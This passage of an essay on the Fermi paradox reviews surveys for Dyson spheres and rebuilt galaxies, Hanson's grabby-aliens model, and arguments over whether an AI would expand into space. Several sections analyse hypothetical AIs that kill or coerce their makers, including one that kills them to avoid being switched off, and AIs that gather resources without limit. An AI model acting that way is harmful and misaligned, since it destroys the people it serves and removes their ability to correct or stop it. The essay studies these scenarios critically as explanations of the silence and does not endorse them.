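We might detect such a civilisation by its waste heat, since almost all the energy it used would end up as heat. A Dyson sphere would dim its star and glow in the mid-infrared, at wavelengths about twenty times longer than visible light. If a civilisation surrounded most of the stars in its galaxy with collectors, the whole galaxy would dim and glow in the same way.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports a search for such galaxies among about 100,000 observed by WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. No galaxy in the sample could contain a civilisation that turns more than 85 per cent of the starlight into heat. Fifty galaxies glowed strongly enough that the share could be above 50 per cent. One of these is Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies whose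 glow has a natural explanation. Most of the others probably have one too, because dust around young stars gives off a similar glow. In a galaxy without dust, a share of only a few per cent would stand out.

A survey that finds no rebuilt galaxies sets an upper limit on how common they are. If a fraction $f$ of galaxies are rebuilt and the survey would recognise every one, the chance of finding none among $N$ galaxies is about $e^{-fN}$, which falls below five per cent once $f$ exceeds $3/N$. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses this rule to set limits for a sample of nearby galaxies. Applied to 100,000 galaxies, the rule means that at most about three in 100,000 are more than 85 per cent rebuilt.

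In a newer search, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026), Lacki examined about three million galaxies, the most distant over two billion light years away, and found none that had been rebuilt. Lacki concluded that civilisations spanning a whole galaxy effectively do not exist in the observable universe. But the search could detect only galaxies in which very cold material hides all the starlight. It could have missed a civilisation that used half the stars or ran its machines warmer.

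Radio searches lead to a similar conclusion. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds that at most about one moderately large galaxy in a million has a transmitter with the power of an entire galaxy. At some frequencies the limit is looser, at one in two thousand. There is hardly any limit on how common much weaker transmitters could be, because most galaxies naturally give off radio waves of that strength.

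### Rebuilt stars

A civilisation might surround only a few stars with energy collectors, known as Dyson spheres. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars within 1,000 light years for unexplained infrared light. Seven candidates passed their checks, all small, cool stars known as M dwarfs. The light was consistent with Dyson spheres that caught between 7 and 17 per cent of each star's output.

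In a later paper from the same project, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three candidates with weaker signals, for a total of ten, labelled A to J. The stars looked like ordinary M dwarfs. None showed clear signs of youth, which would have suggested that the star still had a disc of dust left over from its formation.

The infrared light might also have come from another source, such as a dusty galaxy far behind the star, which can blend into it in WISE's blurry images. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* by comparing each star's exact position with the centre of its infrared glow and looking for faint neighbours in sharper images. Radio observations had already traced the glow of candidate G to a galaxy. Ren and colleagues found strong evidence of background objects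 for B and C, suggestive evidence for A and marginal evidence for H and J. They found no obvious sign of one for D, E, F or I.

Then Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) looked at D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope, whose images are much sharper. The images showed a distant galaxy right beside each star that accounted for the extra light. Only F and I still show no sign of a background object. D and E had looked just as clean, so F and I may well have background galaxies too.

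The original search had underestimated this risk. Suazo and colleagues estimated that about one star in 80,000 has a suitable galaxy close enough behind it to confuse WISE. They applied that rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But some of those stars were detected only because a galaxy behind them had added its light, so the rate should be applied to all five million stars, which gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues think that is too many, because other checks would have caught some of them, but chance could still easily produce seven candidates.

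If F and I are also galaxies, the project has found no Dyson spheres among five million stars. That would be limited evidence against Dyson spheres in our galaxy, because the search covered only about one in 50,000 of its stars, and the checks that remove dusty young stars might also remove a real Dyson sphere.

### A galaxy full of probes

All these searches look for enormous construction projects. A solar collector of one square kilometre, as far from its star as Earth is from the Sun, catches about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ of the star's light. A billion of them would catch only a few billionths of it, while the Hephaistos candidates seemed to catch around a tenth. Every star in the galaxy could have a probe factory without these surveys detecting any of them.

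Probes could be in our solar system, where a 10 kg machine would be far harder to spot than the small asteroid colony Hanson mentioned. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* counts the absence of such objects as evidence against the existence of old civilisations with self-running industry, but nobody has searched the asteroids closely enough to know that the objects are absent.

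Even fast expansion can be hard to see. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, one Dyson sphere is enough to launch probes to every galaxy in reach, and we would be unlikely to notice one in another galaxy. They add that a civilisation could hide with little extra effort if it wished to.

The silence is therefore good evidence against the paperclip-making AI, but much weaker evidence against one that sends a few small machines to each star and then leaves it alone.

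### Grabby aliens

Because civilisations that rebuild everything are so conspicuous, we can estimate how common they are, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to do in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands in all directions at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it takes over, prevents anyone like us from arising there, and lasts unless another grabby civilisation replaces it. They call all other civilisations "quiet".

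The model starts from the puzzle of why we have appeared so early in the universe's history. If life must pass $n$ hard steps to reach our level, the chance that it has done so by time $t$ grows as $t^n$. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. We should therefore expect nearly all civilisations to appear long after today, around small stars that burn slowly.

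Hanson and colleagues argue that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, after which no civilisation like ours can arise in empty space. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore live early, before the universe fills.

The model has three parameters:

- **The number of hard steps.** Like the burglar's hardest locks, hard steps on Earth should be spaced roughly evenly. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests about twelve steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues use six, and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.
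- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.** They assume that our date is a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin. This doesn't require us to become grabby. Someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, without actually jumping.
- **The speed of expansion.** If grabby civilisations were slow, we should see several of them, most looking larger than the full Moon. We see none, so they probably travel at more than half the speed of light.

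From these, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. About one arises per million galaxies, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they should meet a grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

Quiet civilisations could be more common than grabby ones, but the ratio would have to exceed ten thousand to one for us to expect even one other quiet civilisation in the whole history of our galaxy. For us to expect one that is active now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million to one, even if each lasted a million years. A ratio that high would mean that a large part of the filter is still ahead of us.

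The three estimates depend on the puzzle behind them being real. Planets around small stars may be poor places for complex life, because of flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would make us typical only if it ruled out nearly all such planets and the number of hard steps were also low. That seems right, but nobody yet knows how habitable those planets are. The model also uses the empty sky to estimate the speed, so the empty sky can't count as evidence for the model.

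A grabby civilisation could consist of machines that killed their makers. If the model's estimates are right, such machines arise in at most about one galaxy in a million. This limit doesn't apply to AIs that kill their makers but don't expand into space, because the dead civilisations would count as quiet.

### Too fast to see coming

The speed estimate depends on the fact that, as Lewis noted, a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light gives little warning. If one started a billion light years away and expanded at half the speed of light, we could watch it for a billion years before it got here. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, we would have about ten million years. Some people have offered this effect as a solution to the whole puzzle.

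This changes what we should expect to see. Ignore the expansion of the universe, and imagine civilisations that start at random places and times and expand at speed $v$. Among those whose light has had time to reach us, the share that have not yet arrived themselves is

$$1 - \left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^3.$$

If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, 88 per cent of those whose light has had time to reach us would not have arrived yet, so we would see nearly all of them in the sky. The share falls to 27 per cent at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and to 3 per cent at 99 per cent. At such speeds, almost every civilisation we might have seen would already be here, and we would never have evolved. Observers who did evolve would therefore usually see no expanding civilisations.

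Carl Shulman, who has written about AI risk and the long-term future, has replied that this still leaves us to explain why nobody has come. Suppose that on average ten such civilisations had started close enough and early enough for us to see their light by now. If they travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, between nine and ten of them should have reached us, and the chance that none had would be about one in 16,000. Faster travel makes their absence harder to explain, because a faster civilisation can reach us from more galaxies.

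One objection to that figure is that we could not have found ourselves in a place that somebody had already taken over. How much this weakens the argument depends on how we weigh hypotheses that allow different numbers of observers. But the objection doesn't show that expanding civilisations are common. In Hanson and colleagues' model, they travel very fast and already hold nearly half the universe, yet begin in only about one galaxy in a million.

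If an AI discovered a way to travel faster than light, we would never see it coming, however far away it started. Known physics offers no practical way to do this. Faster-than-light travel would also make our survival even more surprising, because many more places could have sent something here. At ten times the speed of light, a civilisation could reach a thousand times as much space in the same time, so there would be a thousand times as many such places. Hanson and colleagues also mention that a civilisation might set off a collapse of empty space, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it touched. That too would give no warning, and it evidently hasn't happened close enough and long enough ago to have reached us.

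## Would an AI want to expand?

Whether an AI that can travel between stars would do so depends on its goal. Some goals, such as keeping shelves stocked or winning a war, have no obvious connection with space. People who expect an AI to expand usually argue that its goal hardly matters, because matter and energy help with nearly every goal and almost all of both lies beyond Earth. That argument holds for only some goals, and a single clause in the AI's instructions can determine whether it applies.

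### The instrumental argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would develop the same few tendencies. A system that pursues a goal does better if it understands and improves itself. As it improves, it turns its goal into a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and chooses the action it expects to score highest. It then protects this function from tampering, protects itself from harm, and gathers resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that an AI will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

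Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People with many different goals fill in tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to do it. An AI could likewise gather resources because they are useful for its goals, without greed or any wish to dominate, so the only human traits it would need are general intelligence and lasting goals.

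Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, we can't count on a very intelligent AI to outgrow an interest in material things, but we can't assume that it values them for their own sake either. The prediction that it will expand has to rest on instrumental goals:

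1. The AI has a goal that reaches into the future, and it can work out what would help.
2. More matter and energy would make success at least slightly more likely, or the result slightly better.
3. Once the AI can build a self-replicating probe, collecting matter and energy from other stars costs very little.
4. Nothing else that the AI cares about outweighs the gain.

If all four premises hold, the AI will send out probes.

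The third premise is plausible because the AI needs to produce only one successful probe. Bostrom concludes that expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to strengthen the planet's defences, or to run computers that worked out how to manage it better. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could recount them after making them, and then check its counting. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would never have a reason to stop if checking didn't require it to give up anything it cared about.

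Bostrom is mainly describing a *singleton*, an agent with no serious rivals. An AI that had killed its makers and taken over their planet would probably be one, at least until it met a rival. But he says even a singleton might leave a technology alone if it had no use for it, if the technology required too many resources, or if its final goal ruled it out. It might also have made a binding promise not to use the technology, or fear that the technology would threaten its own stability. He adds that an AI with powerful rivals might find the resources already taken.

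### Guarding a statue

Suppose a museum tells an AI to keep a marble statue safe. At first the statue has a one per cent chance of coming to harm, and each layer of protection that the AI adds halves the remaining risk. After $n$ layers the risk is

$$r_n = \frac{0.01}{2^n}.$$

The early layers might be a vault and some guards. Later ones might be a defence against asteroids, then spare factories on other planets, and eventually outposts around other stars to watch for approaching danger.

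If the AI's goal is to make the statue as safe as possible, every layer is worth adding. The twentieth cuts the risk from about one in 50 million to one in 100 million. A museum would never pay for that, but the AI has no other use for its resources, so it will add a twenty-first. At some point, sending out probes may be the most efficient remaining way to make the statue safer.

Even this AI has one possible reason not to expand. A probe light years away would be hard to supervise, and its descendants might malfunction and come back as rivals. The AI should launch probes only if they remove more risk than they add. That depends on how reliably it can copy itself, which we can't work out from a theory of its goals.

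Now suppose the museum asks for 99.9 per cent safety. Four layers achieve this, with a risk of about 0.06 per cent. An AI that adopts the first plan it finds that meets the target will stop there. But a plan that begins with conquering the galaxy also meets the target, so the AI needs a rule that favours modest plans. If the AI's goal is instead to maximise the chance that it has reached 99.9 per cent, it may doubt its measurements and keep adding layers.

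The target also needs a time limit. Keeping the statue 99.9 per cent safe for a century allows an average risk of about one in 100,000 a year. Keeping it that safe for five billion years allows about one in five trillion a year. The AI would also have to deal with the death of the Sun, and might have to take the statue to another star.

Another way to limit the AI is to charge it for side effects. Suppose each layer costs it 0.0001 points, so its score is

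$$1 - r_n - 0.0001\,n.$$

The sixth layer cuts the risk by about 0.00016, which is more than the charge for adding it. A seventh would cut the risk by only 0.00008, less than the charge, so the AI stops at six layers, with the statue 99.98 per cent safe.

It is hard to decide what counts as a side effect. If the penalty covers only damage on Earth, the AI can take apart asteroids without being penalised. If it covers only what the AI does itself, the AI incurs a small penalty for launching one small probe and none for the probe's billion descendants. To keep the AI at home, the penalty would have to cover everything its machines and their copies ever did.

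### Deadlines and impatience

Some goals leave no time for expansion. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent AI whose only desire is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Similarly, a probe sent to the nearest star would take more than eight years to bring anything back, so it couldn't help with a goal that the AI must achieve within a week.

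Other goals have no deadline, but the AI cares less about things the later they happen. This is called discounting. It seems likely to rule out expansion, which pays off slowly, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't. Suppose that the AI's discount rate is $i$ per year, and that a probe launched $t$ years from now costs $c$ and brings in resources worth $v$ after a further $d$ years. Launching it is worthwhile if

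$$\frac{v}{(1+i)^{t+d}} > \frac{c}{(1+i)^t}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v > c\,(1+i)^d.$$

The launch date $t$ cancels out because the AI discounts the cost of a later launch as heavily as the benefit. If probes are worth launching today, they will still be worth launching in 100 million years.

The delay $d$ doesn't cancel out, though, and Bostrom leaves it out as a constant factor. If a slow probe needs 400 years to reach the nearest star and the AI discounts future value at one per cent a year, the resources there must be worth at least 50 times as much as the probe to justify sending it. At five per cent, they must be worth about 300 million times as much.

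An impatient AI that only wanted energy might still travel to another star, since every second a star like the Sun gives off over eight trillion times the kinetic energy of a 10 kg probe. Another star would probably be worth much less to an AI that wanted to protect a statue on Earth. Impatience can therefore keep an AI at home if its goal is also there.

### Signals and second thoughts

An AI may have a reason to expand even if it cares only about a signal inside its own hardware, as an AI that sets its own score to the maximum does. Daniel Dewey has argued, according to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, that such an AI may gather energy and space, and try to prevent interference, so that nobody can stop it from rewarding itself.

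The computer that stores the score then plays the same role as the statue. If the AI wants a high score only for the present moment, it already has what it wants. If it wants to be as certain as possible of having a high score for ever, it has reason to build defences for the computer. And if it wants an ever larger number, it will always have a use for more memory, because each extra bit doubles the range of numbers it can store.

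Some people argue that even an AI with a small goal should secure resources, because it may have misunderstood the goal. The museum might have meant all statues, including any on other planets. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its goal is much larger, and that the galaxy would then be worth a million times the price of a probe. The expected value of launching a probe is a thousand times its price.

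But the AI should also consider that the museum may have wanted it to leave other stars alone. If that is as likely as the larger goal, and disobeying would be as bad as achieving the larger goal would be good, the two possibilities cancel out. Probes that have copied themselves across many light years would also be very hard to recall. An AI that is unsure of its goal therefore has a good reason to develop the ability to expand, but a weaker reason to use it straight away. The stars will last for billions of years, so unless the AI fears a rival, it can spend a thousand years thinking first.

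### Random desires

Bostrom thinks that an extremely wide range of goals would make expansion worthwhile for an AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he used the same reasoning to suggest that an existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent AI. Gallow tests this reasoning with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws its desires at random. A *world* is one complete way that things could turn out, and $D(W)$ is a number for how much Sia likes world $W$. No world has a head start, and knowing how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes another. Sia chooses the act $A$ with the highest expected utility,

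$$EU(A) = \sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W),$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if Sia does $A$.

In a one-off choice between two acts, the odds are even. Sia is as likely to prefer launching a probe to not launching it as the other way round. Gallow does find three biases in more complicated choices:

- **Towards predictable results.** An act that could lead to many different worlds has an expected utility that averages over all of them, so it is less likely to be extremely good or extremely bad. With three or more options, the best one is therefore more likely to be predictable.
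- **Towards keeping its desires.** If Sia changed its desires, its later choices would often be worse by its present standards.
- **Towards having more choices later.** An option that leaves many worlds open is more likely to include Sia's favourite.

Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, better technology or more resources, and concludes that the argument only weakly supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

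Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their goals, but most of them sensibly don't try, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. A common reply is that a superintelligence would find resources much easier to get. Gallow answers that the downsides of pursuing something are just the things an agent doesn't want, so we can't say they are small for Sia without assuming something about its desires. If Sia loves calculating the digits of pi, it may not want to take even a short break to build a probe.

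The even odds are weaker evidence against expansion than they seem. They apply to a one-off choice, but resources are useful mainly because of what an agent can do with them later, and a one-off choice gives it no later chance to use them. Gallow's third bias is more relevant. In one example, Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends as soon as it takes one. If there are 100 prizes, Sia takes the first only if that is its favourite, so it waits 99 times out of 100.

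If staying at home for good leads to one possible future, while sending out probes keeps 99 others open, then by the same reasoning a Sia with random desires would almost certainly send the probes. Gallow warns that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival or power. Sia might even prefer repeated games of Russian roulette to a safe option that ended the game, because each round it survived would bring another choice. Distant probes are also hard to predict, which counts against launching them. Still, there are vastly more ways to arrange a galaxy than a planet, so the bias towards more choices seems to favour expansion.

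But that conclusion depends on the assumption that the desires are random. A typical Sia cares as much about the arrangement of rocks around a distant star as about anything on Earth. People, however, train AIs for particular tasks. Gallow agrees that a trained AI may well want to do its task, but sets this aside for the sake of argument. We can't infer from either the even odds or the 99 per cent how likely a real AI is to expand. For that, as Gallow says, we need evidence about what desires AI systems will have, if any.

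### Useful without maximising

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, doubts that a useful AI would have to maximise anything. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview about counterarguments she published in 2022, she describes goal-directedness as a spectrum. An AI that makes an appointment for you has to check your calendar and call the right person. That makes it goal-directed enough to be worth paying for, but it doesn't follow that it would take over the telephone network to make the appointment more certain.

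Grace adds that employers often want people who know their role and don't interfere with the rest of the company, rather than maximisers, and that they may want the same from AI. One interviewer contrasts telling an AI to maximise the number of paperclips in the world with telling it to act like a smart chief executive of a paperclip company. Grace likes the example but points out that chief executives sometimes think about how to maximise paperclips, so an AI that imitated them could still become dangerous.

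Another interviewer suggests that AIs with long-term goals would eventually outlast the rest. Grace agrees that there is some pressure in this direction but doubts that it is the strongest. Cows, for example, are numerous because people like to eat them, not because they have long-term goals. Similarly, while people decide which AIs to copy, the ones they find useful will spread.

This is a good reason to think that most AIs would not want to expand, but most of the AIs Grace describes would not take over a planet either. The argument from the silent sky concerns the AIs that did take one over, which may be much more ambitious than average. Once their makers are dead, nobody is left to choose AIs that stay within their role.

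### Machines without ambition

The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio have suggested another reason to expect machines not to expand into space. In a 2024 *Scientific American* article, they wrote that posthuman evolution would not involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". Living things tend to spread because their ancestors did, but machines that design their own successors need not inherit that tendency. Walton quotes and disputes the article in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*.

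Walton, an earth scientist, replies that natural selection requires only things that vary, pass on their differences and survive at different rates, and that these don't have to be living cells. Software already varies, and developers constantly choose which versions to keep. If an AI spread across the galaxy, its copies could not remain identical, because messages between them would take years and each copy would have to adapt to local materials. The copies best at spreading would become the most common.

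This explains why expansion would be hard to stop once it had begun, but not why an AI would launch its first probe. A single AI that never copied itself would not be subject to natural selection, and Walton accepts that an AI determined to avoid evolution would have to stay at home. Omohundro, Bostrom and Gallow all expect an AI to protect its goals, which might give it good reason to avoid evolution, since any copies it sent out would gradually develop different goals. The instrumental argument therefore gives an AI a motive to stay at home as well as a motive to leave.

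Rees and Livio are right that machines need not be expansionist, but this doesn't show that they won't be. Their argument removes only one cause of expansion, an evolved urge to spread. The AI that Bostrom describes doesn't need that urge, because it expands as part of a plan.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in a Russian newspaper in May 2026 that AI would suppress expansion pursued for prestige. He expects civilisations to hand more decisions to AI as they become too complex for their members to manage. According to Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, he thinks a truly rational AI would also reject conquest as a motive.

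If the orthogonality thesis is right, rationality alone would not rule out any of these motives. An AI whose final goal was its makers' glory would look for the most efficient way to achieve it, and might decide that more colonies would bring more glory. Popov's argument works better if the makers wanted prestige only as a means to something else, or if the AI never shared their desire for it. Even then, the AI could still want to expand for resources or safety.

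Safety is the main motive for Sergey Ivliev, who replies to Popov in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. A single planet or star system is a single point of failure. Let $p$ be the chance of a disaster that destroys everything there over a given period, $V$ the value of surviving it, and $c$ the cost of keeping backups around other stars. Ivliev argues that backups are rational if

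$$pV > c.$$

A civilisation that uses $10^{16}$ watts, several hundred times as much as humanity, would need only about one seven-billionth of its energy to accelerate one 10 kg probe a year to one per cent of the speed of light.

The formula leaves out the danger that the probes create. If they add a risk $q$ of an equally bad disaster, the condition becomes $(p - q)V > c$, and when $q$ is larger than $p$, launching is never worthwhile. Ivliev expects a careful AI to limit how often its probes copy themselves, and to inspect them. That would reduce $q$, but nobody knows by how much.

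The value of backups also depends on the AI's goal. After a disaster on Earth, a copy near another star could keep calculating pi, but it couldn't protect a statue that the disaster had destroyed. The other motives Ivliev gives, such as preserving knowledge and living species, make sense for a civilisation that values its own heritage, but an AI that killed its makers might not care about preserving their genes.

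Each additional backup also adds less protection. If each site has a one in ten chance of failing in a given period, and sites fail independently, the chance of losing all of ten sites in that period is one in ten billion. An AI that wanted only to avoid a single point of failure could settle around a few nearby stars and replace any outposts it lost. It would have a good reason to expand but little need to fill the galaxy.

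### Would an AI that killed its makers stop there?

Walton also objects to the idea that AI could be the Great Filter. To explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, an AI would have to be aggressive enough to destroy its makers and then have no interest in expanding, which seems contrived.

The objection is strong if the AI killed its makers to use their planet for an open-ended goal. An AI that dismantled cities to build more computers would probably expand beyond one planet, since the resources of other stars would serve the same purpose. There would also be no one left to stop it.

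The case for expansion is weaker if the AI killed its makers because they might have switched it off, since their deaths would remove that danger. An AI that killed to protect itself might also worry about threats from space, but it might judge its own copies more dangerous than any distant aliens. If its goal was limited, a well-defended planet could be enough.

The objection mostly fails if the AI killed its makers as a side effect. Suppose they tell it to eliminate a crop pest, and it releases a microbe that also kills the makers. This shows that the AI was powerful, and that either its goal gave too little weight to their lives or it made a terrible mistake. It doesn't show that the AI wants anything beyond a field without pests. Calling it ruthless suggests that it wants to conquer, which it may not.

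Even if an AI killed its makers as a side effect, their deaths can be evidence that it had an open-ended goal. For example, if it kept building factories until their waste heat made the planet uninhabitable, its growth killed them, and it might well continue to grow. Whether it would depends on whether the activity that killed them had a natural end.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that one powerful AI in ten has an open-ended goal, and that half of these kill their makers. If only one per cent of the AIs with limited goals do the same, about 85 per cent of the AIs that kill their makers have open-ended goals, and Walton's objection is nearly right. But if ten per cent of the AIs with limited goals kill their makers by accident, that share falls to about 36 per cent, and most of the AIs that destroy a civilisation have no obvious reason to leave its planet.

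## Could every civilisation with AI stay at home?

A single AI could have good reasons to stay on its planet, and so could a civilisation that keeps its AI under control. But such reasons explain why we see no sign of other civilisations only if almost every civilisation that could expand acts on them, because just one that expanded could fill the galaxy.

### Almost no exceptions

Suppose that $N$ civilisations become able to expand, and that each does so with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that none of them expands is

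$$(1-q)^N.$$

If there are a million civilisations and $q$ is one in 100,000, each has a 99.999 per cent chance of staying at home. About ten would still expand on average, and the chance of silence, with none expanding, would be only about 0.00005. For silence to be as likely as not, $q$ would have to be about seven in ten million. The table gives the chance of silence for other numbers.

| Chance that each civilisation expands | 100 civilisations | 10,000 civilisations | 1 million civilisations |
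|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes the same point about civilisations that hide or destroy themselves: a cause that stopped 99 per cent of them would do little to explain the silence. The cause could be much less reliable if there were few civilisations. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) allows that almost any social explanation might then be right. For example, some civilisations might never master space travel, and others might give up soon after they started. Nobody knows how large $N$ is, but the larger it is, the more civilisations must have stayed at home for restraint to explain the silence.

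The formula assumes that civilisations decide independently. A cause that affects all of them in the same way would change the result. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that some barrier stops every civilisation, and that otherwise each expands with a probability of one in 100,000. Among a million civilisations, the chance of silence is then just over ten per cent, nearly all of it from the barrier. A modest chance of a universal barrier therefore explains the silence much better than a strong tendency to stay at home. But any proposed barrier needs an explanation of why no civilisation gets past it.

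### A central power that forbids expansion

AI might make a whole civilisation act as one. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a forum post from 2026, argues that this is probably why we have detected no other civilisations, unless humanity is the first. Building anything large enough to be visible from other stars takes enormous amounts of computing for design, robotics and planning. According to the post, anyone with that much computing would build general AI first, because it brings benefits sooner than space industry does. The post infers that AI keeps civilisations small, because people left to themselves would not do so for long.

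An AI could keep a civilisation at home by killing its makers, persuading them or coercing them. Coercion is the most likely of these, according to the post. Persuasion would have to work on everybody for ever, and an AI that killed its makers would still need a reason to stay at home. People might live comfortably under coercion, but it would still be an AI catastrophe if they had permanently lost power.

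A reader objects that we don't see any civilisations of AIs either, so it doesn't matter whether AIs dominate their makers. The author replies that without domination, we have to explain both why the makers stay at home and why their AIs do. That is a fair reply, but domination only reduces the number of parties whose decisions matter, from perhaps billions on each planet to one. It doesn't explain why that one would stay at home. A ruling AI that wanted to expand could do so more efficiently than a divided civilisation, and if there were a million ruling AIs, nearly all of them would still have to decide against expanding to explain why we see none.

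In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson suggests a motive for staying at home. He expects a strong world government within a few centuries, which would manage economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values. Independent colonies could ignore its rules and might then outcompete the industries at home. They would also lower the status of the central government's leaders. Because distant colonies are so hard to supervise, the government might ban them. Hanson admits that the ban would put the civilisation at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one, but that might be a billion years away, and rulers usually have more immediate worries.

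These motives could be common, since any government that relies on control has something to lose from colonies it can't control. But the ban also has to last. Hanson points out that one sustained failure would undo all the earlier successes, and a reader adds that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. Hanson's *Our Likely Future Filter* proposes world government as the filter ahead of us. In a discussion of it, another reader notes that whatever held expansion back might have to stay in control for half a billion years.

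If a ban has a one in a billion chance of failing each year, it has a 39 per cent chance of failing within half a billion years. The yearly chance would have to be about two in a million billion to keep the expected number of failures among a million civilisations to one over the same period. An AI could probably enforce a ban more reliably than people could, because it could check its copies for errors and would never need a successor. Nobody knows whether it could achieve a failure rate that low.

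The post concludes from this that people working on AI safety should stop assuming that a good future is possible without domination, and should try to make the domination humane. The silence gives this advice little support, because we would also observe silence if civilisations were very rare.

### Limits to growth

Perhaps civilisations fail to expand because they can't sustain rapid growth. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the usual reasoning assumes other civilisations would expand as humans have on Earth, where rapid growth has often ended in collapse. They think, for example, that the people of Easter Island helped cause a major fall in their own population by using up their resources. Other societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, are just as intelligent but have never grown exponentially. If rapid growth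 can't last anywhere, our failure to find other civilisations rules out only those that grow fast, and the galaxy could still contain slow-growing ones or the survivors of collapses.

But filling the galaxy doesn't require fast growth. A civilisation that started at one star and took a billion years to reach all 250 billion stars in the galaxy would have to double its number of stars only once every 26 million years. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that slow-growing civilisations could colonise space, and suggest that they would not have reached us yet. Such civilisations would not have reached us only if they grow extremely slowly or started recently.

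Haqq-Misra and Baum note that resource shortages often drive migration, so a civilisation exhausting its planet might have more reason to launch probes. If it collapsed after it had spread, it should have left ruins, and its colonies would not all have to collapse together. We might have overlooked the ruins, but we would have noticed surviving colonies that were still rebuilding star systems.

Expansion might instead fizzle out. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, points out that the usual argument assumes a civilisation dedicated to expansion will remain so for ever. Without that assumption, Gros finds, our galaxy could contain a substantial and stable population of expanding civilisations. Some simple arithmetic shows how this might work. If each settled star system founds $m$ others on average, and $m$ is less than one, the average total number of settled systems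 is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}.$$

With $m = 0.9$, a civilisation settles ten systems on average, including its own, and then stops. One civilisation could plausibly expand this way without filling the galaxy. But if $m$ is even slightly above one, the expansion may never stop. Natural selection among the colonies, which Walton described, could raise $m$ over time.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a barrier that would be harder to avoid. They start from research on cities, where wages, patents, crime and energy use grow faster than population because people in larger cities have more contact with one another. If these quantities grow as population to the power $\beta$, and $\beta$ is about 1.2, a city twice the size has about 2.3 times as much of each. The population $P$ then changes at the rate

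$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{Y_0}{E}P^{\beta} - \frac{R}{E}P,$$

where $Y_0P^{\beta}$ is the flow of resources into the city, $R$ is the cost of supporting one person and $E$ is the cost of adding one. Whenever $\beta$ exceeds one and the city is growing, the equation predicts an infinite population in a finite time. No city can supply that, so it has to innovate or collapse. An innovation restarts the process, but the time until the next crisis is roughly proportional to

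$$\frac{1}{P^{\beta-1}}.$$

When the population is a thousand times larger, crises therefore arrive about four times as often.

Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole world into one such city. Eventually crises would come faster than people could innovate, an outcome Wong and Bartlett call burnout. They add that contact between AI systems might push $\beta$ above two. The times between crises would then add up to a finite total, so the civilisation could not last beyond a certain date however well it innovated. It could escape only by giving up unlimited growth in favour of stability, which they call a homeostatic awakening. They cite the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as a small example. Whether the civilisation burned out or chose stability, they argue, it would stop expanding.

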